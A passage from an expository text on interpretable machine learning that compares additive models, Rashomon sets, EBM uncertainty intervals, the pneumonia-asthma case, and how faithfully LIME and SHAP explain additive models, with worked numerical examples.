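The choice of fitting method matters too. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models without pairwise terms to ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 records from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four methods had almost the same average AUC across the datasets. EBMs and another form of boosted trees scored 86.6%, smooth splines 86.5%, and FLAM, a method that favours flat curves with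 few jumps, 86.4%.

The models' curves were much less alike. In a dataset that records whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, were arrested again, the spline model had a strong effect for race. A variant of the EBM that always works on whichever feature reduces the error most had almost none, even though the two models' AUCs were close (74.3% for the spline and 74.5% for the EBM variant). The spline model's predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay in jail, while FLAM's curve was flat.

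An auditor who sees only the EBM variant's graph might conclude that race plays no part in the predictions. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can absorb the effect of race through features that correlate with it. They prefer the ordinary EBM for finding bias because it takes the features in turn, which spreads an effect over all the features that carry it. They add that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causes.

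Models with nearly equal overall accuracy can also treat small groups differently. On the Florida data, the variant's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them. The evidence is somewhat stronger in a census dataset on incomes, where the loss rose by 5.3% overall and by 19% for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The two models' AUC differed by just 0.2 percentage points on both datasets. With a 1% margin on the loss, the models would count as equally good on the Florida data but clearly unequal on the income data, so whether two models are "equally accurate" depends on the chosen measure and margin.

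Accuracy also doesn't show which curve is right. Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with outcomes generated by known additive models, then tried to recover the curves. Each method did best on data from a model of its own kind. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based methods still put jumps in it.

### Finding the range of good explanations

A simple first test is to fit a few models by different methods and compare how much each feature contributes to the prediction for the person in question. If age contributes between +0.7 and +0.9 in all of them, the explanation is better supported than if its contribution ranges from −0.2 to +1.5. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the models may just happen to be alike. Zhong and colleagues found that refitting on random subsets of the data gives models too similar to represent the whole Rashomon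 set.

Zhong and colleagues map the set of good models directly. Once the bands of each feature are fixed, an additive model is a list of numbers, one per band plus a constant, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The good models form a single bulging region around the best one. Zhong and colleagues fit the largest ellipsoid they can inside this region, then search it for the models that rely least and most on a given feature. On a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was the most important feature in every good model. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin similarly sorts features into those that matter to all good models, to none, or only to some. The ellipsoid also gives the smallest and largest number for a single band, which is the range of what the feature can contribute to the prediction for a person in that band.

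The method can also test a suspicious jump. In an intensive-care dataset, risk drops suddenly where the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, is about 330. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 good models from the ellipsoid. The curve jumped down at that PF ratio in 7,012 of them and up in some of the others. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that narrow range, so almost any value there would have fitted the data.

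Chang and colleagues found a drop at 332 in the same dataset but explain it differently. Doctors often don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the filled-in values should have made the band crowded. Perhaps the teams drew their bands in slightly different places. Either way, the drop has nothing to do with lungs. The first thing to ask for is a count of the patients in the band.

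### How far the curves would move with new data

The Rashomon set describes the models that fit the records at hand. A separate uncertainty arises because those records are a sample. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty for an EBM is the bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data and measures how much each curve changes.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, change the fitting so that they can calculate the uncertainty instead. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones. Their version keeps a running average, so that after round *b* the function for one feature is

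*f*_b = ((*b* − 1)/*b*) *f*_{b−1} + (λ/*b*) *t*_b

where *t*_b is the new tree and λ is the learning rate. Each tree fits whatever the current model still gets wrong, roughly *y* − *f*. The average therefore settles where *f* = λ(*y* − *f*), or *f* = λ*y*/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 that is half the true effect, so the method doubles the curve at the end. (A second version leaves out a feature's own earlier trees when fitting its next one, and needs no such correction.)

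The benefit is that each point on the settled curve is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data, with weights *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on that one can compute. If the noise in each outcome has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√(Σ*r*ᵢ²), and for large samples it follows a bell curve. That gives three kinds of interval. Suppose a model predicts body weight from height alone, σ is 10 kg, and the square root is 0.1:

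| Interval | What it should contain 95% of the time | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The true average weight at this height | 2.0 kg |
| Reproduction | The prediction of a new model fitted to fresh data | 2.8 kg |
| Prediction | The weight of a new person of this height | 19.7 kg |

A narrow confidence interval around a curve thus promises very little about any one person.

Fang and colleagues tested the second version on simulated data with 1,000 records and 5 to 20 features. Its 95% intervals for the model's total contained the true value about 95% of the time. Bootstrap intervals for an ordinary EBM did so only 29% of the time with 5 features and 51% with 20. This is a serious failure, because many people take these error bars at face value. But the new intervals were five to seven times as wide, and the new model's error was 29% higher than the EBM's with 5 features and 72%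 higher with 20.

The intervals also rest on strong assumptions: the true relationship is a sum of one-feature functions, the noise is equally large for everyone, and the features do not overlap too much. Fang and colleagues leave pairs that share features and yes-or-no outcomes to future work, so the method does not yet cover a model of loan default or heart attacks. For those, the bootstrap remains the practical choice, and it seems wise to treat its error bars as a minimum.

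### The pneumonia case

Asthma was linked to a lower risk of death from pneumonia because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. That link would have passed all of these checks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces it to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a separate program that learned readable rules found the asthma pattern, and the researchers realised that the networks had surely learned it too.

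The researchers could have corrected how the networks handled asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, which had the same asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

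Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 one-feature functions and 10 pairwise functions to records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or random forests (0.846). Its asthma term was negative too. Changing the type of model would hardly have helped, since rules, logistic regression and the additive model all linked asthma to lower risk. More records from the same hospitals would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The asthma term's contribution described the model exactly and was true of the patients in the records, but it was still wrong as medical advice.

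Because the pattern was visible, an expert could correct it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it is more cautious, but the model would still treat asthma as harmless. The expert would have to use medical knowledge to set a positive value, because the records contain little about what happens to asthma patients who don't get intensive care.

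Other curves also showed patterns that might need correcting. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients, too, got care earlier. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 because someone had entered all normal rates as zero, which left no recorded rates in that range.

Deleting a term from the fitted model leaves every other curve unchanged. Dropping asthma from the data and refitting the model, however, can let correlated features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease take over part of its effect. The same mistake then reappears in terms that a reader is less likely to question.

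## Estimating an explanation for a black-box model

The checks so far use a model's own curves and tables. A hospital that has bought a risk model with a secret formula doesn't have these, but it can enter data for invented patients and record the model's scores. LIME and SHAP both build explanations from queries like these.

### LIME: a small model fitted around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues begin by dividing the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Each part can be present or absent. LIME then takes four steps:

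1. Make altered copies of the case. For a message, LIME chooses at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. For a photograph, it greys out patches.
2. Query the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is e^(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the two and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the black box's outputs from the parts that are present, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting for more. To keep the result short, LIME first selects a fixed number of parts and then fits coefficients for those alone.

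The coefficients are the explanation. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

The hospital alarm that goes off only for patients with both a fever and low blood pressure is small enough to do by hand. Suppose a patient has both signs, the sample contains all four possible versions of the patient equally often, and each sign we remove halves the weight:

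| Version of the patient | Alarm | Weight | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and low blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.44 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at −0.44 and adds 0.67 for each sign. It doesn't exactly match any of the four outputs, including the one we wanted to explain. The coefficients also depend on the width. They rise to 0.91 if each removed sign cuts the weight to a tenth, and fall to 0.50 if all versions have equal weight. Nothing about the alarm determines which width is right.

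### SHAP: averaging over orders

SHAP replaces the choice of width with a rule that Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint winnings among its members. Here the members are features and the winnings are the model's output. We reveal the patient's features one at a time, record how far the expected output moves at each step, and average over all possible orders. For a model with *p* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

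φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. The value function, *v*(*S*), is the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the features in *S*.

Most models can't run with features missing, so a program has to work out *v* indirectly. It keeps the patient's values for the features in *S*, copies the others from someone in a set of background data, and queries the model. It repeats this for many background people and averages the outputs. For the patient with both signs, the alarm gives these values on two wards where the signs occur independently:

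| What we know about the patient | *v* if each sign occurs in 50% | *v* if fever occurs in 90%, low pressure in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fever | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

On the 50–50 ward, learning about the fever raises the expected score by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second. The fever's contribution is the average, 0.375, and low blood pressure contributes the same amount. On the ward where nearly everyone has a fever, the fever adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so it contributes 0.075, while low blood pressure contributes 0.475. On both wards, the contributions and the starting value add up to 1.

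These numbers follow from the purified form of the alarm. On the 50–50 ward, each sign's own effect was 0.25 and the interaction between them was another 0.25, so each sign's Shapley value of 0.375 is its own effect plus half the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general rule that a Shapley value is the feature's own effect, plus half of every pair effect that involves it, a third of every three-way effect that involves it, and so on.

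Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because there are so many sets of features. The 23 features in the credit records form 2²³ sets, about 8.4 million, and each set needs its own average over the background data. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which works like LIME but with different weights. With ten features, a copy that keeps either one or nine of them gets 70 times as much weight as a copy that keeps five. LIME gives the copy that keeps one feature the least weight of the three. In Kernel SHAP, copies that keep all or none of the features get infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up to the model's output. A regression with these weights gives the exact Shapley values if it uses all possible sets, and an estimate if it uses a sample of them.

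### What people use now

SHAP now includes more than the original 2017 algorithm, Kernel SHAP. The main interface of the SHAP software package offers permutation, partition, tree, linear, deep, exact and additive algorithms, but not Kernel SHAP. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call SHAP one of the dominant ways to explain black-box models. LIME remains a standard reference point, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses it as a leading example of methods that alter the input.

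*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) advises computing SHAP values exactly whenever there is enough compute. For models with more than a few features, this usually requires a model structure that an algorithm can exploit. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists decision trees and their ensembles, linear models, and several more specialised kinds of model. For other models, people estimate the values from a sample of queries to the model.

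Many of the best estimators now fit a second model, whose Shapley values are easy to compute, to the queried outputs. This can leave an error that no number of queries removes, because the second model may be unable to match the black box. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that avoid this problem, with estimates that approach the true values as the queries approach all possible sets. One of these methods is OddSHAP, which the paper introduces. On a health dataset with 79 features, its mean squared error was about a sixtieth of that of simple permutation sampling with the same number of queries.

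### Sampling error

Permutation sampling draws random orders instead of using every order. For the alarm on the 50–50 ward, a single random order gives the fever a credit of either 0.25 or 0.50. The average of 100 orders has a standard error of 0.0125, and using 400 orders halves it. Rerunning the program with a different random seed gives an estimate of this error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned early on that LIME's results are also uncertain because they depend on a random sample.

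Running each order both forwards and backwards reduces the error considerably. If the fever comes first in one direction, it comes second in the other, so one pair of runs gives the alarm's exact answer, 0.375. The same is true of any model whose interactions involve at most two features, because each feature in an interaction comes after the other in one of the two runs. Kernel SHAP can do something similar by querying every set together with its complement (the features it leaves out). Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this works in general. Shapley values depend only on the differences between *v*(*S*) and *v* of the complement, so anything the two values have in common is noise for this purpose.

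The background data are also a sample. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) criticize many methods for reporting a single average without any measure of the uncertainty this sampling causes. Interactions among many features need the most background data. When Bordt and von Luxburg used 500 background records to decompose a model of commuting times, they found interactions among four and five features, some of which vanished with 5,000 records. Using all 133,549 records changed the results very little.

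### A form too simple for the model

More queries cannot help if the explanation's form cannot represent the model's behavior. No linear model matches the alarm on all four versions of the patient, so LIME would get at least one wrong even with unlimited samples. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of present or absent patches cannot express it.

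SHAP values always add up to the output, which makes the same limitation harder to see. For example, a second model might compute 0.75 × fever + 0.75 × low pressure − 0.5. On the 50–50 ward, both this model and the alarm give a patient with both signs a score of 1, with a starting value of 0.25 and a contribution of 0.375 from each sign. But if the fever went away, the alarm's score would drop to 0 and the second model's to 0.25. The SHAP values are correct for both models, but we can't use them to determine which one we have.

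Shapley values can hide a feature's influence completely. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature's interactions can have opposite signs and cancel out, leaving it with a contribution of zero. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) objects that Shapley's framework assumes an additive structure that people rarely check.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates the problem with the example of identifying a creature from its legs and wings. Someone who is told that a creature has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. If they then learn that it has three wings, they will probably assume that it lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A single weight for "wings" can't describe this, because the importance of wings depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs.

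Mittelstadt and colleagues also read the weights in LIME and SHAP as sensitivities, meaning how much the output changes when a feature changes a little. That is roughly right for LIME if the altered copies of the input it uses stay close to the original, but not for SHAP. Suppose an additive model's curve for age jumps at 65 and is flat after that. A 68-year-old patient can have a large SHAP contribution from age even though being a year older or younger would change nothing. This is because SHAP compares the patient with the background population and gives no extra weight to the model's behaviour close to the patient.

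### The choice of baseline

The two wards gave the same patient different contributions because they supplied different background data. A single reference patient can serve as the baseline instead:

| Baseline | Starting value | Fever | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with neither sign | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A patient with a fever only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ward with each sign in 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
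| Ward with fever in 90%, low pressure in 50% | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

Each row exactly answers a different question. A nurse who asks why the alarm went off for this patient and not for the feverish patient in the next bed needs the row that gives low blood pressure all the credit. As with purified contributions, an explanation has to include its baseline, and explanations with different baselines don't contradict each other.

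Programs that explain image models often use an all-black picture as the default reference, which can distort the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that black pixels are themselves features. If a model recognises a panda partly by its black ears, SHAP can't attribute any of the prediction to those black pixels, because they match the reference.

### Queries on unrealistic inputs

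Mixing one person's values with another's can produce impossible people. In the heart-attack data, where everyone left school at 18, a program that explains the score of a 68-year-old will at some point combine an age of 30 from the background data with the patient's 50 years since leaving school. The model still returns a score, but no training record constrained that score. LIME has the same problem when it deletes words at random or greys out half a photograph. Molnar and colleagues note that this matters most when the model relies on interactions. In a purely additive model, changing the age has the same effect whatever the other values are, so impossible combinations do no harm.

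Lundberg and Lee's original value function averages only over people who share the patient's known values, so it avoids impossible combinations of values. The copying procedure is a shortcut that assumes the features are independent. The original is now called the conditional (or observational) version, and the shortcut is called the interventional version. The conditional version is harder to estimate and changes what a contribution means.

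Suppose a model computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, where both features average zero and have a correlation of 0.8, and a person has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. The model's output is 1. If we learn *x*₁ first, we expect *x*₂ to be 0.8, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1.8, then falls by 0.8 when we learn that *x*₂ is 0. If we learn *x*₂ first, the expected output stays at 0, then rises by 1 when we learn *x*₁. Conditional SHAP averages the two orders, which gives *x*₁ a contribution of 1.4 and *x*₂ a contribution of −0.4. A feature that the model never uses can also get a contribution if it correlates with one that the model does use. An auditor who found a nonzero conditional SHAP value for race in a model like COMPAS therefore could not conclude that the model uses race.

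*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for nearly all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one depends on the model's outputs for people who could not exist. I think the interventional version is better for explaining a fitted model, since its contributions at least come from what the model computes. The conditional version is more useful for studying how the features are related.

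### What exact computation removes

For tree ensembles, an algorithm called TreeSHAP follows each tree's branches and computes Shapley values without sampling sets of features. Many people call the results exact, which is true of the calculation but leaves most of the other problems in place:

| Source of inexactness | With more queries | With exact Shapley values for trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Shrinks | Gone, for the given background data |
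| Form too simple | Stays | Stays if the trees combine features |
| Choice of baseline | Stays | Stays |
| Unrealistic inputs | Stay | Stay in the interventional version |

The documentation for SHAP's tree algorithm describes two options. Users can supply background data and select "interventional", or they can select "tree_path_dependent", which instead uses the number of training records that went down each branch. The second option needs no invented people, but it uses a different value function and can give different contributions. Two analysts can therefore run an exact algorithm on the same trees for the same person and get different numbers without either making a mistake.

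### Rudin's argument

Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong." If a readable explanation matched a black box on every possible input, it would be the same function as the black box, and people could use the explanation and discard the original. A model that really is too complicated to read therefore can't have a readable explanation that is right for every input. Rudin concedes that if such an explanation did exist, the original model would have been interpretable.

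Ribeiro and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model, so they aim only for faithfulness near one case. Rudin doesn't think partial faithfulness is good enough. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which cases it gets wrong have little reason to trust it in any of them.

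Mittelstadt and colleagues reply, in effect, that science also relies on approximations of this kind. Engineers use Newton's physics every day, but they know that it fails at very high precision and at very large or small scales. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves say that explanation methods generally come without information about where they fail, so their view on this point is closer to Rudin's than the comparison with physics suggests.

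The argument is sound for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but it applies less directly to SHAP values, which describe one case against one baseline. Fever does contribute 0.375 on the 50–50 ward, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the score would fall by 0.375 without it. More importantly, as Rudin notes in brackets, a method that doesn't use the model's formula might still happen to have a form that fits the model perfectly.

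### When an explanation from outside is exact

Ordinary SHAP gives one value per feature, which makes it an explanation of order 1. An explanation of order 2 also gives a value for each pair, and one of order *n* gives a value for every group of up to *n* features. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model is a sum of functions of at most *n* features each, a Shapley-based explanation of order *n* recovers those functions exactly. Ordinary SHAP therefore recovers additive models without pairs, and order 2 is enough for an EBM with pairs.

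The theorem requires either the interventional value function or the conditional one with independent features. It applies to exact Shapley values, so an explanation estimated by sampling still has sampling error. The model must also be additive on the scale being explained. The heart-attack model adds up log-odds, so SHAP recovers its curves from the log-odds but not from the probabilities, where a feature's contribution depends on the order in which features are added.

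The reason is easiest to see for a model without interactions. Suppose we already know some of a patient's features and now learn the age. In the interventional version, this doesn't change the expected value of the blood pressure function or any other feature's function, so those functions cancel out when we subtract *v*(*S*) from *v*(*S* with age). This leaves the age function at the patient's age, minus its average over the background data. The difference is the same whichever features we already knew, so every order gives the same value and averaging over the orders loses no information. The result is the model's own age curve, centred on the background population. In the conditional version with correlated features, learning the age changes the expected values of the other functions, and the cancellation fails, as it did for *x*₁ + *x*₂.

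Interactions work similarly. The size of a pair effect is *v*(both) − *v*(one) − *v*(other) + *v*(neither), and a three-way effect is a similar sum of eight terms with alternating signs. If every function in the model uses at most two features, each function omits at least one of any three features. Learning the omitted feature doesn't change that function's expected value, so the eight terms cancel in pairs and the three-way effect is zero. An explanation of order 2 then has no leftover effect to divide among its lines. For the alarm, it gives exactly the purified form.

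(As with purification, there can be several ways to write a model with pairs. The theorem promises a correct one that fits the chosen background data, which may not be the one in the software's own tables.)

The result holds in practice. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on the commuting records and ran Kernel SHAP on it with the default settings. The contributions for place of work fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* tests a harder case, with three features whose correlations range from 0.58 to 0.90. On a linear model with curved terms and on boosted trees with one split each, general-purpose SHAP algorithms agreed with specialised ones to within 10⁻¹² and reproduced the models' components. According to the post, small differences appear with more than about ten features, when programs have to sample, or with different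 background data.

Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, shows that if one feature enters a boosted trees model additively, SHAP recovers that feature's curve up to a constant, even if the rest of the model isn't additive.

An explanation computed after training can still be exact, provided its form can represent the model's structure. For example, Yang and colleagues merge shallow boosted trees into tables after training, and the tables reproduce the model exactly. Conversely, an algorithm designed for exact answers fails when the model doesn't fit its form. According to its documentation, SHAP's additive algorithm gives incorrect answers for models with interactions. *Shapley Values of Structured Additive Regression Models* presents an efficient algorithm for additive models that include interactions.

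A weaker form of Rudin's conclusion still holds. Any model with *p* features is a sum of functions of at most *p* features, so an explanation of order *p* is always exact. But with ten features, it can have 1,023 terms. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest that predicted income from ten features relied on interactions of very high order, so a shorter explanation would have left out a good deal. An outside explanation of a model like that has to be either incomplete or too long to read.

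When a model is hard to describe as a sum, a different kind of explanation may still fit. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts a person's outcome from the outcomes of the most similar people in the records. Bordt and von Luxburg found that these classifiers also have high-order interactions, which makes them hard to describe this way. But a list of the neighbours and their outcomes explains each prediction completely.

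Someone who can only query a model can test whether ordinary SHAP fits it. They compute interventional SHAP values for many people and plot each feature's contribution against its value. In an additive model, everyone aged 68 gets the same contribution from age, so the points form a single curve. Scatter around the curve means the model has interactions or the program took too few samples, and taking more samples will show which. If every feature gives a single curve, the model must be additive for the people tested, because the contributions add up to its output. The test needs several people at or near each value, since a curve can pass through any set of points if no two people share an age.

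## Measuring the error of an estimated explanation

LIME and SHAP are normally used on models that nobody can read, so there is nothing to check their explanations against. But they also run on glass-box models. We can let an explainer query an additive model without giving it the formula, then measure how far its estimates are from the model's real contributions. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) consider this the most reliable kind of test because it compares an explanation with what the model computes, not with what people think it should have used.

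### Putting both sides in the same form

A fair comparison takes several steps:

1. Compute every term of the additive model for one person.
2. Run the explainer on the same person, using only the model's outputs.
3. Convert the explainer's numbers into contributions. SHAP values already are contributions. LIME gives coefficients, so multiply each by the person's value for that feature.
4. Put both sides on the same baseline.
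5. Group the terms that share features, and add up each group.
6. Measure the distance between the two lists of totals.

The baseline matters because the zero point of a model's own table is arbitrary. In the shifted version of the heart-attack model, the patient's age contributed +1.8 and the average person's +1.0, so SHAP would correctly report the difference, +0.8. Carmichael and Scheirer add the +1.0 back to SHAP's value so that the shift doesn't count as an error.

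Grouping deals with interactions. Suppose the heart-attack model also has a term for diabetes and a pair term, and an explainer returns one number per feature:

| Term | True contribution | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Blood pressure | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Age and blood pressure together | +0.1 | |
| Diabetes | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The explainer doesn't list the pair separately, and there is no single correct way to split the pair's +0.1 between age and blood pressure. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MatchEffects, therefore puts age, blood pressure and their pair in one group and diabetes in another. The true totals for the two groups are 1.4 and −0.2, and the explainer's are 1.3 and −0.1.

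The study's main measure of error is cosine distance, which treats each list of totals as an arrow. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In this example it is only 0.002, although the explainer gave diabetes half its true contribution. Cosine distance can therefore be tiny even when a small contribution has a large relative error. Doubling every contribution in one list doesn't change it either, because the arrow still points the same way, so the study also measures ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

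Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) acknowledge a weakness of grouping in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*. If one term of the model involves every feature, all the terms fall into a single group, and any explanation with the right total gets a perfect score. They therefore also report how well the two sets of terms match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the 2023 study, SHAP scored 0.98 on Boston house prices and 0.97 on COMPAS, but 0.66 on the FICO credit data and 0.50 on images of handwritten digits, so the error figures for the last two are a less detailed test of its explanations.

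### Results on invented formulas and real records

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with 2 to 1,024 features and with interactions among two or three features. Many of the features had no effect. They also fitted additive models to real data, using either splines or small neural networks for the terms. For the digits, they used an image network restricted so that each term combined two pixels. They mostly used the explainers' default settings. The table gives the average cosine distance for three of the five explainers. Partial dependence, the simplest, sets one feature to the same value for everyone in the data and averages the model's predictions.

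| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Splines | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Splines | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit | Splines | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | Networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Digits | Image network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 |

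SHAP's distances of 0.000 to 0.003 on the spline models fit the theory that it recovers additive models. LIME's distances of 0.709 to 0.949 on the same models correspond to an angle close to a right angle between its contributions and the real ones, so the two were only weakly related.

Part of LIME's error probably comes from the conversion in step 3. If an age curve jumps at 65 and is flat around 68, a linear model fitted close to a 68-year-old patient would correctly find a slope of zero. Multiplying that slope by the patient's age would give a contribution of zero, whatever the true contribution is. The results are a good reason not to read LIME's coefficients as contributions, but they don't show that the coefficients are wrong as slopes.

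The errors can matter to an auditor, because one variable in the Boston data is derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town. Carmichael and Scheirer compared this variable's true contributions in the network model with the estimates, dividing the typical error by the spread of the middle half of the true values. This ratio was 0.13 for SHAP and 3.04 for LIME, whose estimates captured little more than the average contribution. MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, missed the variable's effect entirely.

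On the invented formulas, every explainer's error tended to grow with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME explained only 39% of the formulas, against 91% for SHAP, partly because its altered copies included values for which a formula was undefined, such as a negative number inside a logarithm. LIME's error appeared to fall as features were added only because LIME had failed to explain the harder formulas.

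These results show less about how SHAP handles interactions than they appear to. Exact interventional Shapley values give every group its true total, however complicated the interactions inside it, by the same cancellation that lets SHAP recover additive models. SHAP's errors on this test must therefore come from the computation, which sampled sets of features and replaced the full background data with 100 summary points. Better sampling and more background data would reduce these errors. The test can't detect a misleading split of credit within a group, because it compares only group totals.

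### Good predictions with the wrong credit

An explanation's contributions add up to a prediction of the model's output, but an accurate prediction doesn't show that the individual contributions are right. In the diabetes example, the true contributions and the explainer's both add up to +1.2, even though every one of the explainer's contributions is wrong.

Carmichael and Scheirer checked whether the explainers that predicted best were also the most faithful. The rank correlation between predictive accuracy and faithfulness was 1.0 for the networks on COMPAS, but 0.35 for the networks on Boston house prices and 0.2 for the splines on the credit data. These correlations are rough because each is based on only four or five explainers. Still, they show that a low prediction error does not establish that an explanation attributes the output to the right features.

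### Why regression coefficients are the wrong yardstick

Some earlier tests compared explanations with the coefficients of a linear model. A coefficient is the effect of one more unit of a feature, whereas a contribution is how much the feature adds for a particular person. Suppose a model adds 0.04 to the log-odds per year of age and the average age is 48. A 68-year-old is 20 years above average, so age contributes 0.04 × 20 = +0.8. For a 48-year-old, age contributes zero, but an explainer that correctly gave zero would fail a test that used 0.04 as the right answer. Measuring age in months would also divide the coefficient by twelve without changing anybody's contribution.

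Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, criticise the OpenXAI benchmark for this mistake, because it expects the same answer for everyone. They use the coefficient times the person's value instead. They tested LIME and SHAP on 20 regression datasets and 20 classification datasets, and measured the rank correlation between the sizes of the true and estimated contributions:

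| Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier whose log-odds are also a sum of one term per feature. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that neither method can currently be trusted for high-stakes classification.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with SHAP's near-perfect results on COMPAS and the credit data, which are also classification tasks. Rahnama and colleagues gave the explainers the log-odds, and on that scale a logistic regression is a weighted sum, just like a linear regression. An explainer that can only query the model cannot tell them apart, so the drop from 0.920 to 0.212 must come from the data or the scoring, not the type of model.

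Mismatched baselines are a likely cause, because SHAP centres its contributions and this test does not centre the true ones. Suppose 60% of people are married and the model adds 1.0 for them. For an unmarried person, the true contribution is 0 but SHAP gives −0.6, which moves marriage from the bottom of the ranking towards the top. The team standardised numerical features to average zero, which avoids the problem, but the yes-or-no columns that encode categories don't average zero. For logistic regression, SHAP scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the banknote, breast cancer and Pima diabetes datasets, which have no categorical features, and −0.06 on the Adult income data, where 8 of 14 features are categorical.

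Mismatched baselines can't fully explain SHAP's low scores, though. SHAP scored only 0.22 on a spam dataset with 58 numerical features. Rank correlation drops when features that barely matter change order, and a dataset that size may have many of them. Rescaling the numerical features to run from 0 to 1 moves their averages away from zero, which should have lowered SHAP's score, but it rose slightly, from 0.212 to 0.239. SHAP's low scores are weak evidence against it until someone repeats the test with matched baselines.

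How accurate an estimate appears can also depend on the measure. Rahnama and colleagues give an example with true contributions of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42 and estimates of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12. The estimates rank the features in reverse order, so the rank correlation is −1, but the cosine distance is only about 0.2.

### How methods spread an interaction

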